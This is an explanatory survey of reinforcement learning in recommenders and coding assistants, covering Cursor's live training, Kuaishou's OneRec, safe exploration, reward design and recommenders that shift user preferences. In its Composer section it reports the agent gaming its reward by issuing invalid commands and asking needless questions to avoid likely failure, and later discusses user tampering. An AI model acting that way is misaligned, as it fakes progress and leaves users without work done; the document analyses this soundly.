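Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company retrains Tab's model on these reactions several times a day.

A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

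$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so showing it pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains with the same policy gradient as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender. Instead of using importance weights, it releases each new version to users and collects their reactions to that version before the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so each round covers at least 25 million, though many lead to no suggestion.

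The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

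The company reported these figures itself, and didn't publish the underlying rates or compare the model with one trained on older reactions. The result shows that live training can produce a model good enough to become the default, but not how much of the improvement came from training live. Acceptance is also a limited measure, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

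In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs coding tests and releases the new version only if it finds no significant decline. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

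Training on live users also exposed faults in the reward. Composer sometimes issued an invalid command, and Cursor at first left those cases out of the training data. If a task has a one in five chance of success, and success earns 1 and failure −1, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average. An invalid command earns nothing, which is a better score, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor corrected both faults by changing how it calculated the reward.

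Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, since real users notice when their work doesn't get done. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But in both cases the reward didn't capture what users wanted. In the second, staff noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and without their change the reward would have kept encouraging the questions.

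Cursor also still trains models on simulated work. It says that a later model, Composer 2.5, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the company removes a feature from a working program and has the model rebuild it, with automated tests as the reward. A computer is much easier to simulate than a person, so training on simulated tasks and training on live users can complement each other.

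### Whether OneRec learns from its users

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of training that run side by side in OneRec, the recommender of the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. Only one of them uses real reactions from users. Kuaishou describes OneRec's reinforcement learning as "on-policy", which sounds like live learning but means that the policy trains on its own current choices.

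In the first, the model trains on a live stream of what people watched. The system discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time, and the model is trained by supervised learning to predict the videos in the rest. OneRec handled about a quarter of requests, so part of the stream came from its own recommendations and part from the older system's.

For reinforcement learning, the current model generates 512 videos for each of 1% of users in the stream. A separate neural network, the reward model, gives every video a score that combines the chances of a click, a long view, a like and so on. Training then makes videos that score above their group's average more likely, as in SimRec. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated model replaces the one generating the videos.

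When YouTube's bandit explores on 1% of traffic, real people see the results. The users in Kuaishou's 1% don't have to watch those 512 videos, so this step poses no risk to them. The current policy chooses the videos, but the reactions to them are predicted.

On these grounds, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* criticised OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, in 2026. It argues that such systems learn to agree with the reward model instead of pursuing long-term reward. The paper makes this criticism briefly in its introduction and doesn't test it experimentally, but Kuaishou's own description largely supports it. The score covers one video at a time and doesn't account for what the user does afterwards. In effect, OneRec's reinforcement learning solves a contextual bandit problem with a simulated user that gives only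 one response.

OneRec can therefore exploit errors in the reward model, as a policy can with any simulator. Kuaishou's offline tests would not reveal these errors because they use the same reward model's score. When OneRec generated 512 videos instead of 8, that score rose from 0.08 to 0.34, while the predicted chance of viewing rose only from 94.4% to 95.1%. Some of the increase in score may be real, but if the score is that of the best video in each set, it would rise with a larger set even if the differences between videos' scores were pure noise.

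In live tests, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its lighter version. The report also gives significant gains in a seven-day measure of user activity, which the reward doesn't include. These results are evidence that OneRec does more than raise its own reward model's scores. But they reflect the whole system, including the supervised training on real behaviour and a new architecture. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* found that nearly all of the gain disappeared when no second model chose among OneRec's candidates.

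The criticism is right about what the reinforcement learning optimises, but it doesn't show that users are worse off in the long run. A better reward model could also predict users' visits the following week. The policy would still be learning from predictions, and someone would have to check them against actual visits.

### Why these companies can afford it

YouTube's bandit and Cursor's Tab both get feedback within minutes or hours, and most of the reward can be attributed to a single choice. Mistakes also do little harm, because a viewer scrolls past a dull video and a programmer ignores a bad suggestion. But an advertiser can lose a day's budget to a bad bidding policy, which is why Alibaba kept its live exploration close to a safe policy.

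A small set of approved choices makes learning from live users safer, but it isn't essential. YouTube screens its videos before the bandit can show them, whereas Tab can write almost anything. The risk with Tab is tolerable because the programmer sees each suggestion before it changes her code and can refuse it. A video feed protects its viewer less, since she has seen at least part of a video before she can reject it. Composer's mistakes do more harm than Tab's, and Cursor tests each new version before release.

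Operators must also be able to undo a bad update. YouTube can turn off the exploration slot while the rest of the recommender keeps running, and a wrong estimate disappears when the video leaves the pool after a few days. A company that keeps old versions of a neural network can restore one within minutes. But undoing an update doesn't bring back a user who has left, and it helps only if somebody notices the fault, which hourly checks would not detect if the feed gradually made people less satisfied over six months.

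These conditions favour live learning when the platform can quickly measure progress towards its goal, but they give little reason to use it to improve long-run satisfaction, which is what many researchers want reinforcement learning for.

A changing policy is also hard to approve in advance. Tang and colleagues propose testing the learning procedure itself, using historical data to simulate how it would have learned. Yahoo's replay method did this for one choice at a time. Tang and colleagues extend it to problems in which each choice affects the next situation, though their experiments were preliminary.

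### Introducing new items in stages

A platform can release a few policies one after another and learn from each, an approach that falls between training on a fixed log and learning continuously from live users. The usual safety requirement is that a new policy should do at least as well as the current one. Gupta's thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, enforces this by training a ranking policy to raise the lower end of the confidence interval for its performance. He warns that such guarantees can fail if users don't click the way the method assumes, and develops a second method that doesn't depend on assumptions about clicks.

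New items make the requirement harder to meet because they don't appear in the log. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (October 2025) first requires that a policy should, with high probability, earn at least 95% of the old policy's reward. It checks this with importance weights, which count new items as earning nothing. If a policy copies the old one but gives 10% of its recommendations to new items, its estimated reward is 90% of the old policy's, so it fails the check however good those items are. A policy trained this way was safe in the tests but rarely recommended new items.

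The proposed solution, called DEPSUE, lets good early results pay for later exploration. If $C$ is the minimum reward, $\hat V_-$ is the cautious estimate for the next policy and $\hat V$ is the measured reward of each earlier release, the $k$th release must satisfy

$$\hat V_-(\pi_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \hat V(\pi_i) > kC$$

Suppose the old policy gets 4.0 clicks per 100 recommendations, so the minimum is 3.8. The first new policy gets 4.2. The second then needs a cautious estimate of only $2 \times 3.8 - 4.2$, or 3.4, so it can recommend some new items. Once people have reacted to those items, the log contains evidence about them, so the next estimate doesn't have to count them as worthless.

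The minimum therefore applies to the average over all releases. A later policy may fall well below it, and the users who get that policy may not be the ones who benefited from an earlier one. This definition of safety is reasonable for protecting a company's revenue, but less so for protecting individual users from bad recommendations.

The researchers tested DEPSUE on film ratings and on a set of labelled documents. The table gives results for the documents, where 2,000 of the 10,000 labels were new. Reward is relative to the old policy.

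| Method | Reward, poor old policy | New items chosen | Reward, near-optimal old policy | New items chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from logs, no safety check | 0.84 | 16.7% | 0.56 | 13.1% |
| Old policy, with random new items 5% of the time | 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.98 | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one release | 1.09 | 9.1% | 1.04 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five releases | 1.03 | 10.8% | 0.97 | 2.4% |

Without a safety check, the policy fell below the minimum in all 30 runs. DEPSUE never did when the old policy was poor, and more releases led to more exploration. When the old policy was already near-optimal, the crude 5% method explored twice as much as five releases of DEPSUE and earned slightly more. DEPSUE also fell below the minimum in 2 of the 30 runs in that case. A mature platform probably has a good policy already, so it might do just as well with a small exploration bucket like YouTube's. None of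 these tests involved live users.

### What users agreed to

All of these safeguards protect a measured reward. Whether people should be part of an experiment without being asked is a separate issue, which became a public question in 2014 when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users. It withheld some friends' posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of a given viewing. For control groups, Facebook withheld a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

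People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in one person, but Kramer and colleagues argued in their paper that a tiny effect matters across hundreds of millions of users. Critics doubted that emotions had changed at all, because a program that counts words can mistake "not happy" for a positive statement, and people may match their friends' tone without sharing their feelings.

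The argument over consent was fiercer. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Forbes reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it independently. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

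Defenders of the experiment, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, argued that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed without knowing how this affected their mood, and that it is better to test a practice on some people than to impose it untested on everyone. This is a strong reply to people who object to experiments but accept the ordinary feed, though it doesn't explain why users could not have been told about the experiment. The case for telling users seems at least as strong for live training, where an algorithm picks the changes and researchers may never examine how those changes affected people's moods.

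### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates such changes by requiring large platforms to assess and reduce risks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess whether their services, including their recommender systems, create serious risks to matters such as public health, children, elections and fundamental rights. They must also do so before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must reduce the risks they find, undergo a yearly independent audit and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

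The Act doesn't require a platform to get users' consent to an A/B test or the regulator's permission to launch a new policy. It also doesn't specify how the duty applies to a policy that changes every 45 minutes. On a sensible reading, turning on live learning for a main feed could require an assessment beforehand, but each routine update would not. The assessment would have to cover what the algorithm might learn, since the result isn't known in advance.

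The European Commission has enforced the duty to assess risks before a launch. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a scheme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching and liking videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the scheme and in August 2024 made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

Action on recommenders has been slower. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of switching to a recommender based on the company's Grok model. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommender, infinite scroll and autoplay. Preliminary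 findings are a formal accusation that the company can contest before the Commission decides.

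## Choosing the reward: clicks, watch time, surveys and return visits

A policy can learn from logs, simulated users or live ones, but in each case someone must first choose the number that training will make large. More data helps the policy raise that number but doesn't show whether it was the right one. The music experiments in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* used a simple formula to reward each recommended track:

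$$r = \text{like} + 0.1 \times \text{share of the track played}$$

The "like" signal is 1 if the listener presses the button and 0 otherwise, so one like counts as much as ten tracks played to the end.

Suppose listeners play 90% of a quiet piano piece on average, and 3% of them like it. They play only 40% of a loud new single, but 10% like it. With a weight of 0.1 on listening, the piano piece gets a reward of $0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12$ and the single $0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14$, so the policy recommends the single. The order reverses when the weight exceeds 0.14. At 0.2, for example, the piano piece gets 0.21 and the single 0.18. We can't tell from the log which weight is right, because it records likes and listening but not how much each matters to the listener. An A/B test wouldn't settle this either, because each policy would score higher on the formula it was trained on.

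A designer presumably wants people to be glad they listened, but logs don't record that. The available signals are proxies, and each can mislead. People click before they have seen the content, so rewarding clicks favours tempting titles. Watch time includes videos left running with nobody watching, and it favours a long explanation over a short one that answers the question. Likes come only from people who use the button. Under the music formula, a listener who never presses "like" can add at most 0.1 to the reward per track, while one who does can add 1.1, so the policy is rewarded much more for pleasing the second listener.

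The same signal can also mean different things from different people. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with interaction grounded learning (IGL)* (2023) compares this to tail wagging, which can mean that a dog is expecting dinner or that a cat is disappointed with it. The article argues that no single signal, including the click, is the true reward, and proposes learning a separate reward function for each person.

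### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the scoring in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

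With those weights, and leaving out the adjustments, a holiday photo with 200 likes and two long comments scores 260. A political post with 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments scores 440. Far fewer people responded to the political post, but it scores higher because the angry reactions and long comments in an argument counted as meaningful interactions and earned more points than likes.

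According to the documents, Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread further. People had worked out what the formula rewarded and changed what they posted, an effect that a test on a fixed set of posts could not have revealed.

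Staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts that the system expected people to reshare in long chains. Facebook did so for civic and health information in 2020, but an internal note reported that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook was by then treating this proxy as a target that competed with other goals. In the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps, from five likes to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

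Facebook replied that its ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. One of its engineering executives added that people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. The first reply is reasonable but doesn't address whether Facebook's weights favoured angry posts. The result of setting the angry reaction's weight to zero is fairly direct evidence that they did.

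### Asking users whether they were satisfied

A platform can also ask people what they thought. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Google team tried this on a large, unnamed platform, with the REINFORCE method that YouTube had used. The team first compared behaviour with survey answers for more than two million items that people had watched, read or listened to. The higher the rating from one to five, the more of the item the typical person had finished. But ratings differed widely among people who had finished the same share, so the share finished is a poor guide to what any one person thought.

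Surveys produce very few answers. The platform asks about only one item from a person's recent history, because asking about every item would annoy people, and only about 2% of people respond. For every answer there are thousands of records of behaviour. Survey answers would hardly affect training if the reward used them only where they existed.

The team therefore trained a model to fill in the missing answers by predicting whether the person would give four or five stars. The model is a second output that uses the policy's summary of the user without altering it, like YouTube's estimate of its older policies. When the team tested inputs one at a time, the time a person spent on an item predicted the answer less well than the item's identity did, which is further evidence against using time to measure satisfaction.

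The predicted satisfaction multiplies the ordinary engagement reward. Plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase the satisfying kind. The team got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance of satisfaction was below 75%. Suppose someone watches one video for 10 minutes with a predicted chance of 70%, and another for 4 minutes with a chance of 90%. With minutes as the engagement reward, the three formulas give:

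| Reward | 10-minute video | 4-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 10 | 4 |
| Minutes × chance of satisfaction | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| The same, but zero below 75% | 0 | 3.6 |

Only the last formula gives a higher reward to the video that the viewer probably liked more. It is also sensitive to small errors in the predicted chance, because the first video's reward would be 7.6 if that chance were 76%.

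The live results appear in a later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025). Over more than a month, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93% compared with a policy trained on engagement alone. Both changes were statistically significant, but they were measured using predicted survey answers, although from a separate model. In actual survey answers, five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one-star and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, and none of these had been used in the satisfaction model. Because so many measures agree, users probably did prefer the new recommendations, if only slightly.

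The answers may still overstate satisfaction because people seem more willing to rate things they enjoy, as with the song ratings on Yahoo. Christakopoulou and colleagues gave bad ratings three to five times the weight in training, which stopped the model from predicting that everyone is satisfied. They then adjusted its predictions to match the mix of answers received, so the predictions are still too high if satisfied people answer more often.

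*Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists further weaknesses of the usual customer survey. It captures one moment, and it covers a whole visit, so the company can't tell which part pleased or annoyed the customer. Google's survey avoids the second problem by asking about a particular item. Sinha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to infer ratings from the pages customers clicked through, without training on any survey answers. The inferred ratings predicted purchases better than real survey ratings, which is useful to a shop. This doesn't show that they measure satisfaction better, because a customer can buy something after an irritating visit.

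### Watch time as the goal, with other responses as limits

Kuaishou, the short-video platform behind OneRec, tried to avoid putting watch time and other responses into one sum. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, treat watch time as the goal and shares, likes, comments and so on as limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[V_1^\pi\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[V_i^\pi\right] \ge C_i$$

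$V_1$ is the discounted total of watch time, each other $V_i$ is the total of another response, and $C_i$ is the lowest value of that $V_i$ the platform will accept. A manager may find it easier to decide how many shares the platform must keep than how many seconds of watch time a share is worth.

A sum also has a technical drawback. Every view produces some watch time, but in a public log from Kuaishou only 1.6% of views led to a like and 0.24% to a comment. A single model trained to predict the total mostly learns to predict watch time. Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate value model for each response, and learn the policy in two stages:

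1. For each of the other responses, train a policy that maximises only that response.
2. Train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage.

If there is one such policy, $\pi_2$, the best main policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_2(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $A$ is the extra watch time that a video should bring compared with the policy's average. Suppose $\pi_2$ would show a cooking video 60% of the time and a football clip 40%, and the clip should bring one unit more watch time. When $\lambda$ is 5, the main policy shows the clip 45% of the time. When $\lambda$ is 1 it does so 64% of the time, and when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 83%.

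The engineers choose $\lambda$, so they still decide how much watch time is worth relative to everything else, though less visibly. The method also never checks whether shares or comments reach the minimum $C_i$. Staying close to a policy that earns many shares makes a collapse in shares unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number.

In a live test, Kuaishou compared three policies with its usual supervised ranking model. "Interactions" here means shares, downloads and comments.

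| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The researchers treat a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage policy clearly beat the weighted sum on shares and downloads, but its lead of 0.07 points in watch time was not significant. The policies trained for a couple of days and the test lasted one day, so it doesn't show whether people would still be sharing more videos a month later.

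Viewers commented less under all three policies. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting, which is plausible because it is hard to watch while typing. The reward may also have contributed. It recorded only whether a viewer had interacted with a video, so a share counted as much as a comment. A policy could therefore gain by swapping comments for shares, and a limit on the total would not prevent this.

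### Rewarding the next visit

Minutes and shares matter to Kuaishou partly because it hopes that satisfied people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses return visits as the reward, training a policy to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. The policy's action at each request is to set eight weights, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other responses count in ranking the candidate videos. The user gets the top six. The music researchers fixed weights like these by hand.

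Suppose a user makes ten requests in an evening, sees 60 videos and returns 20 hours later. The system gets one number for all 60 videos, the time until she returned. A funny video in the third batch may have brought her back, or she may have been bored on a train. Working out which recommendations deserve credit is the credit-assignment problem, and it is much harder here than with watch time, which is measured for each video. The return time is also available only hours or days later, after the policy has changed.

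Cai and colleagues use several partial remedies:

- **Discounting by session.** With a discount of 0.95 at every request and 20 requests per session, a return five sessions later would count for only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. They apply the discount only between sessions, so it counts for $0.95^5$, or 77%.
- **Comparing with expectations.** They divide the actual gap by a predicted one, so that the policy gets less credit for people who would have come back soon anyway.
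- **Separate policies for frequent and occasional users.** Otherwise the frequent users, who return quickly whatever they see, would dominate training.
- **Faster signals.** They add the watch time and interactions from each request, with a bonus for unfamiliar situations, to guide the policy while it waits.

The predicted gap is deliberately low, which can keep the reward from distinguishing short gaps from long ones. The team takes the time within which 60% of returns happen, say 10 hours, and multiplies it by the predicted chance that this user will take longer. A frequent user with a 5% chance of taking longer has a predicted gap of half an hour. The system caps the ratio of actual to predicted gap at 3, so any gap above an hour and a half gets the same score for her, whether it lasts two hours or two days.

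The faster signals bring watch time back into the objective. Kuaishou adds seconds watched to the number of interactions, so one like is worth one second of video. In the music study, a like is worth ten full tracks, or half an hour of listening if a track lasts three minutes. On that assumption, a like is worth 1,800 times as much in the music study as at Kuaishou, which the differences between the two products hardly explain. Kuaishou's weights do less damage than this ratio suggests, because the policy also learns from return visits.

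The team used a simulator built from public Kuaishou logs to test the value of planning ahead, which YouTube's experiments had not done. With a basic version of the method that counted only the next return, the gap between visits averaged 2.001 days. Counting later returns as well cut it to 1.961 days, and the full method cut it to 1.892.

In a live test lasting more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than under a standard method that searches for good ranking weights. The number of daily users rose by 0.2%, and the share of people who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. The gains are small, but Cai and colleagues report that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale. Most of the metrics rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20, and Cai and colleagues don't explain why. The live test didn't include a policy trained with the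 same method on watch time alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding returns.

Recent work aims for return visits without waiting for them. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses a behaviour that appears sooner, which is saving something and later coming back to look at it. The system ranks items higher if it expects both. Requiring the revisit too is sensible, since many people save recipes they never cook. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning needs a carefully designed reward and good feedback data, and that each application has its own goals and constraints. It instead learns a "downstream reward" and avoids policy gradients like YouTube's, which it considers hard to train and to deploy across different parts of a product. Both systems, like OneRec, reward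 predicted behaviour instead of actual return visits.

### How engagement can rise while people become worse off

Companies may favour engagement because it sells advertising, but a platform that cared only about its users could make the same mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of a user with an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a reflective "system 2", which decides whether to open the app and knows what else she could be doing. They treat system 2's preferences as her real ones.

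After each item, her reflective side still wants more with probability $q$. While it does, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and using the time elsewhere would be worth $W$. Once it has had enough, she would like to leave, but after each item her impulsive side takes another with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness". Those extra items bring her nothing and cost $W$ each. The expected number of items $T$ and her expected net benefit $S$, if she visits at all, are

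$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she takes although she would rather stop. If $S$ is negative, she doesn't open the app. With $q = 0.9$, $\bar v = 1.3$ and $W = 1$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
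|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The user's engagement rises steadily while her benefit falls, until she suddenly quits. The setting that maximises session length leaves her with no benefit.

Better content can produce the same session length. If the platform keeps $p$ at 0 and raises $q$ to about 0.917, sessions also grow from 10 items to 12, but her benefit rises from 3 to 3.6. An A/B test of session length would show the same 20% increase in both cases. A reinforcement learner rewarded for session length would earn the same reward from either, and a more capable one would get closer to the point where she is about to quit.

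Moreish videos may also be better videos. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness $p$, so that $\bar v = 1.3 + 0.4p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit climbs from 3 to 4 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. As $p$ rises further, sessions keep growing to about 16 items while the user's benefit falls to zero. A platform in this position could raise engagement for a long time while users grew happier, then go too far without any sign of it in its session data.

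In this model, return visits are a better reward than session length because the reflective side decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the benefit is above zero. The woman in the table visits just as readily when her benefit is 1 as when it is 3. On a real platform, people have different alternatives and those with the best ones would quit first, so a drop in return visits could give some warning that the benefit is falling. The warning is weaker if people open the app by reflex.

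The model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. It assumes that each item is independent of the last and that people can judge in advance whether a visit is worthwhile. Some readers will object that it treats the reflective side as the real person, since someone who enjoys silly videos and feels faintly guilty about it may not be making a mistake.

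### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

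The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

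As a rough guide, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time. People would want the tweet from the engagement ranking more about 52% of the time across all topics, only slightly more than half, and about 45% of the time for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had still found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

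This fits the idea that engagement overstates the value of some kinds of content. The stronger claim, that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want, is true here only of political content. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study captured only single moments, before the ranking had time to change anyone's preferences.

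Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person had said they wanted them. The top ten tweets contained less anger and partisanship than the top ten in the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier. However, most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed was more pleasant partly because readers heard less from their opponents.

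Defenders of engagement can fairly reply that stated preferences are biased too. Few users of real platforms answer surveys, as Google's 2% response rate shows, and someone who has just rated 20 tweets may answer carelessly. Which measure is more biased seems to depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People's preference for their own political side appears to be partly deliberate, so asking them to reflect doesn't remove it.

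The pool of 20 tweets also limits the comparison. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. In one variation, Milli and colleagues kept the order people had asked for, but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The researchers, not the participants, chose to count hostility against a tweet, much as Facebook had decided that a comment was worth 30 likes.

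## Recommenders that change what users want

Clicks, ratings and return visits all depend on what a person wants at the time, and a recommender may change what they want. A change caused by the recommender's choices is called an induced preference shift. For example, if a site shows a music fan so much football that she comes to prefer it, she may click more, rate her feed higher and return sooner. All these rewards would rise even though the site got no better at finding music.

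Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. They regard the second as a form of cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender shifts people's opinions as part of a policy to increase later engagement.

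### Why long-run rewards might encourage it

The argument that reinforcement learning will lead to such shifts has four premises:

1. The platform trains its policy for engagement over a long period.
2. What people see now affects what they want later.
3. Some preferences bring in more engagement than others.
4. Training can find this connection and exploit it.

If all four conditions hold, the policy with the highest reward will use some recommendations to shift users towards the preferences that produce the most reward, even if nobody at the company intends this.

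Some large platforms do train their recommenders for long-term results. Kuaishou rewards return visits, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement and retention in several parts of its product. One of these rewards counts whether people take up uses of Pinterest beyond their established interests. This directly rewards a change in what people want, though the change seems fairly harmless. Other systems use shorter horizons. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counted only the next 4 to 10 hours, and OneRec's reinforcement learning scores one video at a time.

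Krueger and colleagues also cite evidence that what people see affects their beliefs: exposure to a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. But a platform's audience can change without anyone changing their mind. If a news site publishes inflammatory stories, moderate readers may leave and readers with extreme views may join. In the click data, this looks much the same as existing readers becoming more extreme. People can also resist the influence of recommendations. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model users who adjust how much they engage with recommended content. Under certain conditions, the recommendations stop affecting their opinions directly in the long run.

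Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some preferences might yield more reward than others because the catalogue may contain more content that suits them, and because strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. It isn't obvious which preferences this would push users toward. A fan of one narrow subject clicks eagerly but may run out of good videos, while someone with broad tastes is easy to please for longer.

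Training may also fail to discover that changing users' tastes can raise the score. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, but hidden if the learner would not discover that behaviour even with plenty of experience. A policy trained on one evening's reactions can't learn from a change in taste that takes months. A policy trained on return visits has a better chance, especially on a platform with many users.

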